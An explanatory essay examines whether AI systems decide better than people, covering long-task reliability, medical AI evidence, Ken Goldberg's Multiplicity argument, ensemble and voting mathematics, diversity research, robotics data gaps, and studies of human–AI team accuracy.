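A manager makes hundreds of connected decisions over months, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. In the comparisons that Margondai and colleagues collected from 2024 and 2025, AI did worse as the work got longer. On research-engineering tasks, the top AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32 hours. When language models ran a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs in which it fell into loops of errors and never recovered. The best agents in a simulated software company finished about 30 percent of their tasks unaided.

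These scores are out of date. By 2026 the best systems could complete some AI research tasks that take an expert days, so people may no longer win by two to one at 32 hours. But the reason for the old pattern may still apply. Toby Ord found that METR's data on agents fitted a simple model in which the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work.

Under this model, an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks has a success rate of 0.5^(t/8) on a task of t hours, so it would complete 92 percent of one-hour tasks but only 3 percent of forty-hour ones. If the work has to succeed 95 percent of the time, the agent could be trusted with tasks of up to about 36 minutes. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes, as people do on long projects, would do better than this. Headlines about day-long tasks usually refer to a 50 percent success rate, so they overstate what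 a company could safely leave to the machine.

Forecasting companies have begun to let their systems make a series of decisions with real money. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, grew by 6 percent between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. With so many accounts on Kalshi, we would expect a few to earn very high returns by luck even if nobody had any skill. No person traded the same amount on the same questions for comparison.

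A fair test of management would have AI agents and experienced managers run the same business with the same budget for the same number of months, with enough repetitions for luck to even out. None of these results comes close to that standard. AI may already run some businesses better than people would, but the evidence so far can't establish that.

### The jagged frontier

Researchers call the boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI is often strong at one task and weak at another that seems about as hard to us. Waymo's cars have very few injury crashes at busy intersections but have driven into road works. AI forecasters match the best people at predicting an event but do worse than them at predicting what would follow from it.

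The same is true in medicine. Futurism's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* reported on a study in one of the *JAMA* journals, in which leading models working from ambiguous symptoms failed to give the correct diagnosis more than 80 percent of the time. Microsoft's MAI-DxO got 80 percent of emergency cases right, probably partly because it could keep asking questions and ordering tests until the diagnosis was clear. People who ask a chatbot about a vague pain usually cannot give it a blood count or a scan, so their situation is closer to the one in the *JAMA* study.

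The journalist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of health data from his smartwatch and received an alarming warning about his heart, according to Hiltzik (2026), in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*. Fowler's cardiologist told him that he was perfectly healthy, and Eric Topol, another cardiologist, reviewed the data and called the warning "baseless". Topol also thought that a health grade from Anthropic's chatbot was dubious. He is generally optimistic about medical AI, but he complained that companies had released these products to the public without testing them enough.

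AI abilities are jagged, so we can't reliably judge an AI's competence the way we judge a person's. If a doctor can identify a rare disease from a few clues, we can safely assume she can tell a healthy heart from a sick one, because these skills come together in people. We can't make the same inference about an AI, and a confident answer is not good evidence that it is right. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models reported 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better calibrated, but users would still need to test them on the task in question.

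Lists of AI's weaknesses also go out of date quickly. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39. About a year later, the best models had passed the experts. On another set of questions, which people found simple, people scored 92 percent and GPT-4 scored 15 in 2023. AI agents have since closed much of that gap. AI has improved more slowly at physical work. Stanford University's 2026 survey of AI reported that robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks.

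### Answers that somebody can check

AI's most impressive achievements of 2026 were in mathematics, where it solved important open problems. We can check a finished proof, sometimes with a computer program that verifies every step. Most decisions can't be checked this way, so these achievements may not mean that AI will soon be equally good at choosing a policy or a medical treatment.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts and a checker rejects all the wrong ones, the chance of getting at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. The failed attempts use only computing time. With reliable checking, a system that is wrong on nearly every attempt can therefore still find a proof almost every time.

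Now suppose a hospital asks the same system 500 times whether a patient should have an operation. If it answers yes 300 times and no 200 times, no checker can pick out the right answers, and the surgeon can operate only once. More attempts no longer make up for a weak system, so the quality of the decision depends on how good its typical answer is. Checkable problems also give AI developers a clear signal to train on. Decisions that play out over years give both machines and people much less feedback.

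Many decisions fall between these extremes. Software tests, for example, catch some bad code but miss errors that nobody thought to test for. AI will therefore probably do well next on decisions where people can detect wrong answers quickly and easily.

### Where no fair comparison exists

Medical treatment is the most important field in which AI's decisions haven't been fairly compared with people's. According to a *Nature Medicine* editorial quoted by Futurism, evidence that AI tools create value for patients, doctors or health systems "remains scarce", while claims that they do are increasingly common. A fair test would randomly assign patients to a doctor's plan or an AI's plan and follow their health. Ethics committees would want a doctor to be able to step in, so the trial would measure a doctor working with AI rather than AI alone.

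Public policy decisions are harder still to judge. If a government requires a vaccine, nobody sees how many people would have died without the rule. This is the selective-labels problem again, but policy lacks the many similar cases that let Kleinberg's team work around it in the bail courts. A government usually makes a choice of this size only once, so even if an AI consistently gave better advice than ministers, proving it might take decades.

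## What is Ken Goldberg's case against "us versus the machines"?

Researchers who test MAI-DxO against doctors, or Waymo's cars against human drivers, compare the decisions of machines and humans. Ken Goldberg rejected the idea of a contest between the two in January 2015, a month after Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. He was in Davos for a World Economic Forum debate on whether machines will make better decisions than humans. In an interview for Robohub's *Forget Singularity, let's talk Multiplicity* (2015), he said most roboticists thought the singularity was "nonsense".

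Goldberg set out his alternative in the World Economic Forum essay *Will machines make better decisions than humans?* "It's not us versus the machines; it's us and the machines," he wrote. He expected the best decisions to come from diverse groups of people working with diverse groups of machines, an arrangement he named Multiplicity.

Goldberg supported the prediction by citing technologies that already connect many people to many machines, and research that he believed proved diverse groups do better than their members. He also thought the differences between people and machines would be useful, because tasks that are hard for one are easy for the other.

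### What people do inside a search engine

Goldberg's main example in *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity* is Google's search engine. When someone types a word or two, Google has to find the relevant pages among billions and rank them. It uses many algorithms on many computers, but it also relies on choices that millions of people make when they write a page, add a link, or click on one result and skip another. In *Multiplicity*, a longer essay from some years later, Goldberg adds spam filters, which improve whenever someone marks a message as junk. He warns that such systems would soon deteriorate if people stopped supplying input.

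That warning is sound. A search engine is meant to find what people want, which keeps changing. But the people in these examples mostly supply evidence, and the software makes the decision. Google's car learned from a diverse set of human examples, but its passengers did not decide when it braked. When Goldberg's laboratory taught surgical robots to do repetitive parts of an operation, surgeons provided the examples in advance.

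A machine that has learned from millions of people can then decide by itself, and some machines need no human examples. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* recalls that nearly a decade ago Google DeepMind trained a program to play Go entirely against itself, and it became better than the top players. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so nobody has to keep telling the program what counts as success. In search, people are hard to replace because their own wishes define success. This gives people a lasting role as the source of the goal, but it doesn't show that mixed groups choose better.

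Multiplicity does not rule out a singularity either. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, told Goldberg after the debate that he agreed with multiplicity in principle. Vinge had proposed teams of people and computers in 1993 but still expected machines to surpass us.

### What Breiman proved about random forests

An ensemble is a set of prediction models whose outputs a program combines into one. In his 2015 essay, Goldberg cited a recent proof that a sufficiently diverse group of machines makes better decisions than any one of them alone. He gave his source in a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article, which Boing Boing's *Robots and humans, working together in harmony?* quotes. Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, he wrote, had proved that an ensemble of many decision trees "will always outperform a single tree" when the problem is complex, the data are noisy and the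 trees differ enough.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. For a tumour, the first question might be whether the cells are unusually large and, if they are, the next might be whether their shapes vary. Each path through the questions ends in a label, "malignant" or "benign". A computer builds the tree by finding, at each branch, the question that best separates past cases with different labels.

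In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew a hundred or more decision trees and combined their votes. He trained each tree on a random resample that left out about a third of the cases, and each branch could use only a few randomly chosen facts. These restrictions weaken each tree but keep the trees from all making the same mistakes.

Breiman compared forests with their own trees on 19 data sets, and the forest made fewer errors every time. On one set, the average tree was wrong in 30.4 percent of new cases and the forest in 3.4 percent. On a set about diabetes, the gain was smaller, from 33.1 percent to 24.2 percent. However, the random restrictions had weakened these trees, so beating their average does not show that a forest beats the best single tree somebody could build, let alone any other kind of machine.

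Breiman's theorems are more modest than Goldberg's sentence. One proves that a forest's error settles down to a fixed value as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does no harm in the long run. Another puts a ceiling on that value:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here ρ is the average correlation between the trees. When there are two possible answers, s, which Breiman calls strength, is one less than twice the trees' average accuracy. Suppose the trees are right 80 percent of the time, so s is 0.6. If ρ is 0.05, the forest's error cannot exceed 9 percent, less than half the 20 percent error of an average tree. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is 36 percent, so the theorem does not rule out the forest doing worse than its trees.

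Breiman wrote that the bound was probably loose, and real forests usually do much better than it guarantees. Goldberg's claim is defensible because he requires the trees to be "sufficiently diverse". A low enough correlation between trees, ρ, guarantees that the forest's error is below that of the average tree, and in this example ρ must be under about 0.11. But making trees less alike usually makes them less accurate, and Breiman advised lowering the correlation while keeping the trees' strength.

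### Averages and votes

A simpler piece of mathematics explains why groups so often do well. When a group forecasts a number by averaging its members' forecasts, this equation always holds:

group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread of their forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the group's. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people forecast 8, 11 and 15. The group's forecast is their average, 11.33.

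| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from 11.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 11.11 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 25 | 13.44 |
| Average | 10 | 8.22 |

The group's squared error is 10 − 8.22 = 1.78, far below the average member's 10, because the low and high forecasts partly cancel. But the member who said 11 beats the group, with a squared error of only 1.

The equation guarantees that the group is at least as good as its average member, and better whenever the members disagree. It does not guarantee that the group beats its best member or that more disagreement helps. If a fourth person joins and forecasts 30, the spread rises from 8.22 to 71.5, but the average error rises to 107.5, so the group's error goes from 1.78 to 36.

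Goldberg noted in 2015 that engineers often reduce errors by having several modules vote. If three modules are each right 70 percent of the time and fail independently, all three are right in 34.3 percent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 percent, so the majority is right in 78.4 percent. Larger groups gain more. A majority of 101 independent voters would be right about 98 percent of the time if each voter were right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each were right 40 percent of the time.

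Now suppose one voter is right 90 percent of the time and the other two are each right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right 79.2 percent of the time, so the best voter would do better alone. Giving her vote more weight cannot raise the group's accuracy above 90 percent, because even when both of the others disagree with her, she is right four times out of five. The best rule is to ignore them.

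Independence matters as much as skill. Suppose three voters each get 7 cases out of 10 right. If no two of them ever miss the same case, the majority is right on all 10. If they all miss the same three, the majority gets 7. If their mistakes overlap in pairs, the majority can get as few as 6, fewer than any one voter. The three Waymo cars that drove into the same closed section of road were not independent decision makers, so a vote among them would not have caught the mistake.

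### Are diverse groups of people smarter?

Goldberg made a similar claim about people, that a group's diversity matters more than its total IQ. His source was a 2010 study in *Science* by the psychologist Anita Woolley and four colleagues. They had 699 people, in groups of two to five, solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgments and negotiate over limited resources. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40 percent of the differences in performance between groups, much as general intelligence does for individuals.

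This factor was only weakly related to the group's average IQ or to the IQ of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, when they took roughly equal turns speaking, and when more of them were women. The researchers linked the last finding mostly to women's higher scores on the emotion test.

None of these three things is diversity, since a group of skilled listeners who all think alike would score well on the first two, and an all-female group would score well on the third. The study is some evidence that a group needs more than clever members, but it did not show that a varied group beats a uniform one. Woolley later studied that question with Ishani Aggarwal, and they found in 2019 that groups with moderate differences in thinking style had higher collective intelligence than groups whose members thought very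 alike or very differently.

Other psychologists doubt the original finding. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and reported in 2017 that individual IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from equal turns or from having more women. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data, also in 2017, and argued that the evidence for a single factor was weak. In 2021 a team that included Woolley pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people. It again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their skill did. Woolley's side has the larger sample, but researchers still disagree about how much members' IQ matters. Either way, Goldberg's sentence goes beyond what Woolley found.

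A better-known argument for diversity is mathematical. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a ring. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 11. It checked the numbers those distances ahead, moved if it found a higher one, and stopped when none was higher. In a group, the next solver continued from where the last one stopped. A group of ten solvers chosen at random found higher numbers than a group of the ten best, by about two points on a scale of 100. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

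Hong and Page also proved a theorem, but in 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that it had almost no content. The theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes gets stuck and that, wherever one solver is stuck, someone in the population can find an improvement. It also allows the group of top performers to be copies of the single best solver. Ten copies get stuck exactly where one does, while a large enough random group includes everyone needed to find the best solution. Thompson's point was that the theorem's conclusion follows directly from its assumptions, so a university or company cannot use it to decide whom to hire.

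Her objection to the theorem is strong, but it matters less for the simulation, in which the ten best solvers differed from one another. The philosopher Daniel Singer reran the simulation and concluded in 2019 that the solvers' diversity did explain the result. With Patrick Grim and others, he also changed the ring so that neighbouring numbers resembled one another, as the values of similar solutions to a real problem often do. The advantage of diverse groups then shrank and could reverse. The original set-up favoured diversity because a ring of random numbers offers little to be expert in.

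Hong and Page's solvers also recognise a better answer as soon as somebody finds one, as mathematicians can with a proof. When nobody can tell which suggestion is best, a group has to rely on averages or votes.

### Does a good group need a person?

Diversity helps averages and votes when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes. None of the theorems requires a human member. Breiman's members were all decision trees. Three language models from different companies would meet the conditions as well as two models and a doctor, if their errors differed as much.

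The case for including a person therefore depends on measurements. Machines that learned from the same internet text may share blind spots that a person who learned differently might notice. But the voter who was right 90 percent of the time could be a machine, and the two less accurate voters could be doctors.

A weaker member can help more when a group combines numerical forecasts than when it votes. Suppose a machine's forecasts have an average squared error of 1 and a person's have 4, their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to forecast too high or too low. A plain average of the two has an expected squared error of (1 + 4)/4, or 1.25, which is worse than the machine alone. If the machine's forecast gets four-fifths of the weight, the expected squared error is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4, or 0.8, which is better than the machine alone.

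A person who forecasts clearly worse than a machine can thus still improve the combined forecast, as long as somebody knows how much weight to give each. The benefit shrinks as their errors become more alike, and in this example the person's best weight falls to zero when the correlation reaches 0.5. Researchers have to test real teams to find out how alike the errors of people and machines are, and whether people give a machine's advice the right weight.

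### Moravec's paradox

Goldberg drew on robotics to explain why he expected people and machines to differ. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that what is hard for people is often easy for robots, and the reverse. Robots can make precise spot welds all day, but they can't clear a dinner table. Goldberg wrote that there were over a million robots in factories in 2015 and almost none in homes.

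He explained the paradox in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A sentence is a one-dimensional string of words from a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000. A rigid object can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, and a hand adds about 20 ways to move. If each joint could take only ten positions, 20 joints would have 10²⁰ combinations.

Counting possibilities does not fully explain the difference, because there are about 10⁴³ possible ten-word sentences. A fair comparison has to include time, and there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible movements made of ten successive hand positions. But most of these movements are useless, just as most strings of words are nonsense. Goldberg acknowledged that image software can compress a picture to 100 or 200 bits, and called this a "glimmer of hope" that robots might need far fewer examples than the raw count suggests.

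His other reasons are more concrete. A drone that drifts a little can correct itself, but a one-millimetre error in a robot's grip can make the robot drop a glass. Cameras capture glass and shiny metal poorly. The way a pencil turns when someone pushes it across a table depends on tiny points of contact under it, which nobody can observe. People cope by curling their fingers around an object so that it cannot slip out whichever way it moves.

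The paradox does not apply to all movement. Robohub reported in April 2026 that a Sony robot had beaten professional table tennis players, whose sport takes extraordinary skill but does not involve picking up unfamiliar objects. Where the paradox does hold, it gives Goldberg less support than he wanted. If a robot does the welding and a person clears the table, they are doing separate jobs, not making a better decision together.

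### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's recent work is about why robots have lagged behind chatbots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train the leading models. Robots instead need video matched to the exact motor commands that produced the movement. The largest such collection he knew of contained about one year's worth.

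He explained the arithmetic on a podcast, A3's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025). The start-up Physical Intelligence had recorded 10,000 hours of people steering robots by remote control, which he rounded to a year. A large model had learned from text that would take 1.2 billion hours to read. At that rate, recording as many hours of robot data would take 120,000 years. Goldberg admitted that the comparison was "somewhat naive" and did not expect closing the gap to take nearly that long. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels may not teach a machine the same amount, so the figure shows that robot data are scarce but not how much robots need.

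No other source of data fills the gap yet. Robots have learned to walk, fly and do backflips in simulation, but simulations get friction and soft materials slightly wrong, and small errors matter when a robot handles objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably recover the exact motion of fingers from two-dimensional footage. Remote control gives accurate data, but Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that it occupies a robot and a person for every hour of recording, and that only part of the recording is useful.

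Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. In four years they sorted 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of data. He has a financial interest in this argument, but Waymo also improves its cars with data from paid work.

Goldberg gave another example in a 2026 talk, which Leiphone published in Chinese as *具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* Tesla had gathered roughly 9 billion miles of driving data, about 50 times as much as Waymo, yet Waymo's cars needed people to take over less often. He credited the engineering that Waymo combines with its learned models, but acknowledged that Waymo's laser sensors may explain part of the difference.

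The gap is already smaller than its name suggests. In September 2026, Goldberg estimated that the world had 10 to 100 years' worth of robot data, between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of what language models have, according to AIhub's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026). The 2025 figure covered only the largest collection made by remote control, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Much of the new data is private. The largest open collection has 3,500 hours, or less than five months.

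### What has changed since 2015

In 2015 Goldberg told the science magazine Nautilus that Kurzweil's argument for the singularity was a fallacy. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman intelligence from the growth of computer power, but Goldberg said a smarter machine needs new algorithms as well as more speed. AI has since advanced through both. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and companies then trained it with increasing amounts of data and computing power.

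By 2025 he accepted that learning from data would "eventually produce general-purpose robots", but he disagreed with the optimists about when. In the 2024 interview he thought the missing breakthroughs might take 10, 20 or 30 years and that surgeons would be needed for at least 30 or 40 years. In 2025 he was willing to bet against humanoid robots in homes within two years and was unsure about ten. These forecasts are compatible with Multiplicity, but they imply that it describes the present and may not remain true.

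He has also changed his mind about what people contribute. In the Nautilus interview he imagined a program that made every possible pair from the titles of 10,000 films. It would produce 100 million ideas, and a person would have to find the few good ones. He told Robohub that computers showed no sign of becoming more creative.

After chatbots and image generators appeared, Goldberg said he had been partly wrong. According to *Can AI be creative?*, from the University of California research institute CITRIS, he still thought people had an advantage because their creativity also draws on lived experience and emotion. He has since described asking a chatbot for a hundred uses for a guitar pick and getting one he would never have thought of, a sail for a toy boat. "That's creative," he conceded, though he was still waiting for a machine to tell a great joke.

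Goldberg's own laboratory now relies on diverse groups of machines in which people play a small part. In one project, a person gives the system a single word, such as "giraffe", and a set of toy blocks. A language model proposes ten designs and compares them, a simulator checks whether the chosen one would fall over, and a robot builds it. In a newer project, AI agents write the robot's code. One agent works on finding the object, another works on planning the grip, and a coordinating program manages them. Goldberg told AIhub that people might add some fine-tuning. He calls this approach the biggest thing since the internet.

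Ambi Robotics has a machine that learned to stack parcels by practising in simulation, and Goldberg thinks it stacks them better than people can. At the company's sorting machines, people step in when a robot drops a package, which happens a few times an hour. Waymo's remote staff guide its cars through unfamiliar situations. In both cases, people are a back-up for a machine that makes most of the decisions, and each company needs fewer people as its machines improve.

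Goldberg's firmest argument for people in 2026 was about human contact. He told AIhub that no robot will ever understand someone's stress and that the world is short of teachers, nurses and carers. But if he needs help getting dressed in old age, he would "take the robot over a stranger". Many patients would probably agree and still want a nurse to sit with them after a diagnosis, even one made by a machine.

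## When does a person working with a machine beat both alone?

Goldberg predicted that the best decisions would come from people and machines together. Since 2020 researchers have published more than 150 experiments that tested people alone, a machine alone and the two together. People usually do better with the machine than without it, which is called augmentation. The pair much less often beats both the person alone and the machine alone, which is called synergy. On average, the pair does worse than the better of the two alone.

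### The average team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from classifying images to detecting fake reviews. Many experiments tested several versions of the machine's help, so there were 370 comparisons in total.

The researchers used Hedges' g to put these different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how far individual scores typically lie from the average), with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose people working alone get 70 percent of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If people with a machine's help average 76.4 percent, g is 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with help would then do better than about 74 percent of the people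 without it.

Vaccaro and her colleagues found that people with AI help did better on average than people without it (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But the pair did worse on average than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither result is likely to be chance. If the better partner scored 80 percent and scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score about 77.7 percent. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

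The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the pair beat both, with a g of 0.46 over the people, but when the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI, by a g of 0.54. One research team found both results across several tasks that used the same screens and the same kind of participants. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and people with the AI 69 percent. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

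Results also depended on the kind of task. When people made decisions by choosing from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, but this result comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Results varied so much between experiments that the overall average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

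Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that sorted cases into categories. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents search for the studies, read them and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53, a little less than in the earlier analysis. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, the pair did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

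The pattern has therefore held through a change in technology, though the evidence has weaknesses. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few participants can have used the strongest models of 2026. Gains over people alone were larger in small experiments than in big ones, which suggests that 0.53 may be somewhat too high. The other 91 percent of comparisons didn't test the AI alone, so they show that the AI helped the people but not whether the people helped the AI.

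Two newer experiments also failed to find synergy. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams check whether published social science results could be reproduced, and reported the outcome in their title, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who had an AI assistant did about as well as the AI alone, but the study was too small to rule out that their odds of success were less than half the AI's or more than three times as high.

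### When overruling the machine pays

Campagner and colleagues' version of Meehl's broken-leg condition turned out to be too weak, but they also worked out what synergy requires. In their set-up, a doctor answers a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. If the doctor never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the final decision can differ from the AI's answer only when the doctor disagreed at first and kept their own answer. As with experts who overrule a formula, the pair beats the AI only if the doctor is right more often than wrong in those cases.

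The same reasoning applies to the doctor's first answers. The final decision differs from them only when the doctor gives way to the AI, so the pair beats the doctor alone only if giving way is right more often than wrong. Synergy occurs exactly when both this condition and the one on overruling hold. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the condition on overruling is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the doctor.

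Real doctors do sometimes abandon a shared answer, perhaps because they look at the case a second time. A complete count has to include those changes:

pair's right answers − AI's right answers = (right overrulings − wrong overrulings) + (right departures from a shared answer − wrong departures)

Campagner and his colleagues counted how often people rightly and wrongly overruled a machine in seven sets of medical data. In one, radiologists looked for knee injuries on 1,548 occasions with help from a simulated AI. They rightly overruled it 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times, a net loss of 36 right answers. They also changed their answer 12 times when the AI had agreed with it, and 11 of those changes were for the worse, a net loss of 10 more. Together, the radiologists and the AI got 46 fewer answers right than the AI alone, or 77 percent compared with 80 percent.

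In another set, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel with help from a real AI tool. They rightly overruled it 954 times and wrongly 251 times. When their own answer matched the tool's but they gave a different final answer, they were right 245 times and wrong 173 times. Together, the doctors and the tool got 775 more answers right than the tool alone and 359 more than the doctors alone.

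| Task | Overruled the AI, rightly | Overruled the AI, wrongly | Gave way, rightly | Gave way, wrongly | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 202 | 238 | 46 | 21 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 71 | 102 | 71 | 12 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk | 410 | 649 | 376 | 75 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 336 | 350 | 184 | 61 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
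| Ulcerative colitis | 494 | 345 | 174 | 141 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 45 | 9 | 38 | 5 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions | 954 | 251 | 827 | 540 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In all seven studies, doctors who gave way to the AI were right to do so more often than not, but they were right to overrule it more often than not only in the last three. Those were also the three studies in which the pair beat both partners and the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, as the 2024 meta-analysis would lead us to expect.

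The theorem follows from how the cases are counted, so it could hardly have failed to fit these data. Nobody can check its conditions for a new team until the true diagnoses are known. A hospital can use it to decide what to count. Unlike overall accuracy, these counts show whether a poor result came from too much overruling or too little.

The knee and colorectal studies also show how well doctors could tell when to trust the AI. In the knee study, doctors and the AI disagreed 507 times. The doctors usually kept their own answer in these cases, whether they were right (91 percent of the time) or wrong (84 percent). In the colorectal study, the doctors kept their answer 64 percent of the time when they were right and only 23 percent of the time when they were wrong.

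The other study with a real AI tool, which used spinal X-rays, had a similar gap of 90 percent against 19 percent. In the five studies with a simulated AI, doctors kept between 59 and 84 percent of their wrong answers. A real tool may give doctors clues about its reliability that a simulated one cannot, for example by failing on images that look odd. But two studies with different doctors and different images are not enough to establish that.

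Campagner and his colleagues blame the four failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts do not fit that explanation well. In those studies the doctors overruled the AI in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements, but often in the wrong cases, and they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

### Why people misjudge a machine's advice

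Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, is the error people usually worry about when doctors use AI. In the colorectal study, when the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the endoscopist switched to the AI's answer in 540 of 1,494 cases, or 36 percent. The radiologists in the knee study did so in only 9 percent. Yet the endoscopists did better with the AI than either did alone, and the radiologists did not, because the endoscopists' willingness to take the AI's advice also led them to correct 827 of their own mistakes. A hospital that tried only to eliminate automation bias could make its doctors' decisions worse.

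These doctors all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. People who see the advice first may rely on it more, especially if they are short of time and know the machine is usually better than they are.

The opposite error is to reject good advice. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes, even when it had done better than a person. They called this algorithm aversion. The hospital in Ann Arbor did much the same when it gave up Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis.

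Across a wide range of tasks, people seem to lose more accuracy by rejecting a machine's good advice than by following its bad advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, collected ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was a deepfake. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, they adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, but kept their own right answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong.

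This may not be distrust of machines in particular. Psychologists have long known that people also stick to their first opinions and give too little weight to advice from other people, because they know their own reasons better than anyone else's.

The habit can explain much of the split that Vaccaro and her colleagues found. Berger and his co-workers write the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser as a sum:

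accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × k + (1 − h) × a × t

Here h is how often the person is right alone and a is how often the AI is right. When the two disagree, k is how often the person keeps a right answer and t is how often the person takes the AI's right answer. The formula assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If a person is right 70 percent of the time, with k at 0.80 and t at 0.34 as in the data, then working with an AI that is right 60 percent of the time gives 42 + 22.4 + 6.1, or 70.5 percent, slightly better than either alone. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the pair scores 56 + 11.2 + 8.2, or 75.4 percent, which is 5.4 points better than the person alone but 4.6 points worse than the AI alone.

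Vaccaro and her colleagues suggested instead that the split arises because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Stubbornness alone gives the weaker AI's partner a gain of only half a point, so something like their explanation is probably needed for gains as large as the nine points in the bird task.

A subtler error is to count the same evidence twice when the person and the machine have both seen it. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and a positive blood test makes the disease four times as likely to be present as absent, a chance of 80 percent. The doctor and the AI both have only this test result to go on, so the AI also reports 80 percent. If the doctor treats that report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and concludes that the chance is 94 percent. A patient who wants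 treatment only if the chance is above 90 percent would then be treated when the evidence doesn't justify it.

Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake, with the effect of an AI's advice equal to the value of the new information it brings minus the harm from using it badly. The paper proves that accurate advice can make a person's decisions worse, which could never happen to someone who combined the evidence correctly.

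Suppose a doctor averages four independent, equally reliable blood pressure readings. If each reading has an expected squared error of 1, the average has an expected squared error of 0.25. A machine then gives her an estimate based on one reading, and she averages it in as a fifth. If that reading is new, her error falls to 0.20. If it is one of the four she already has, it counts twice and her error rises to 0.28. In that case she would have done better without the machine, even though it reported the reading accurately.

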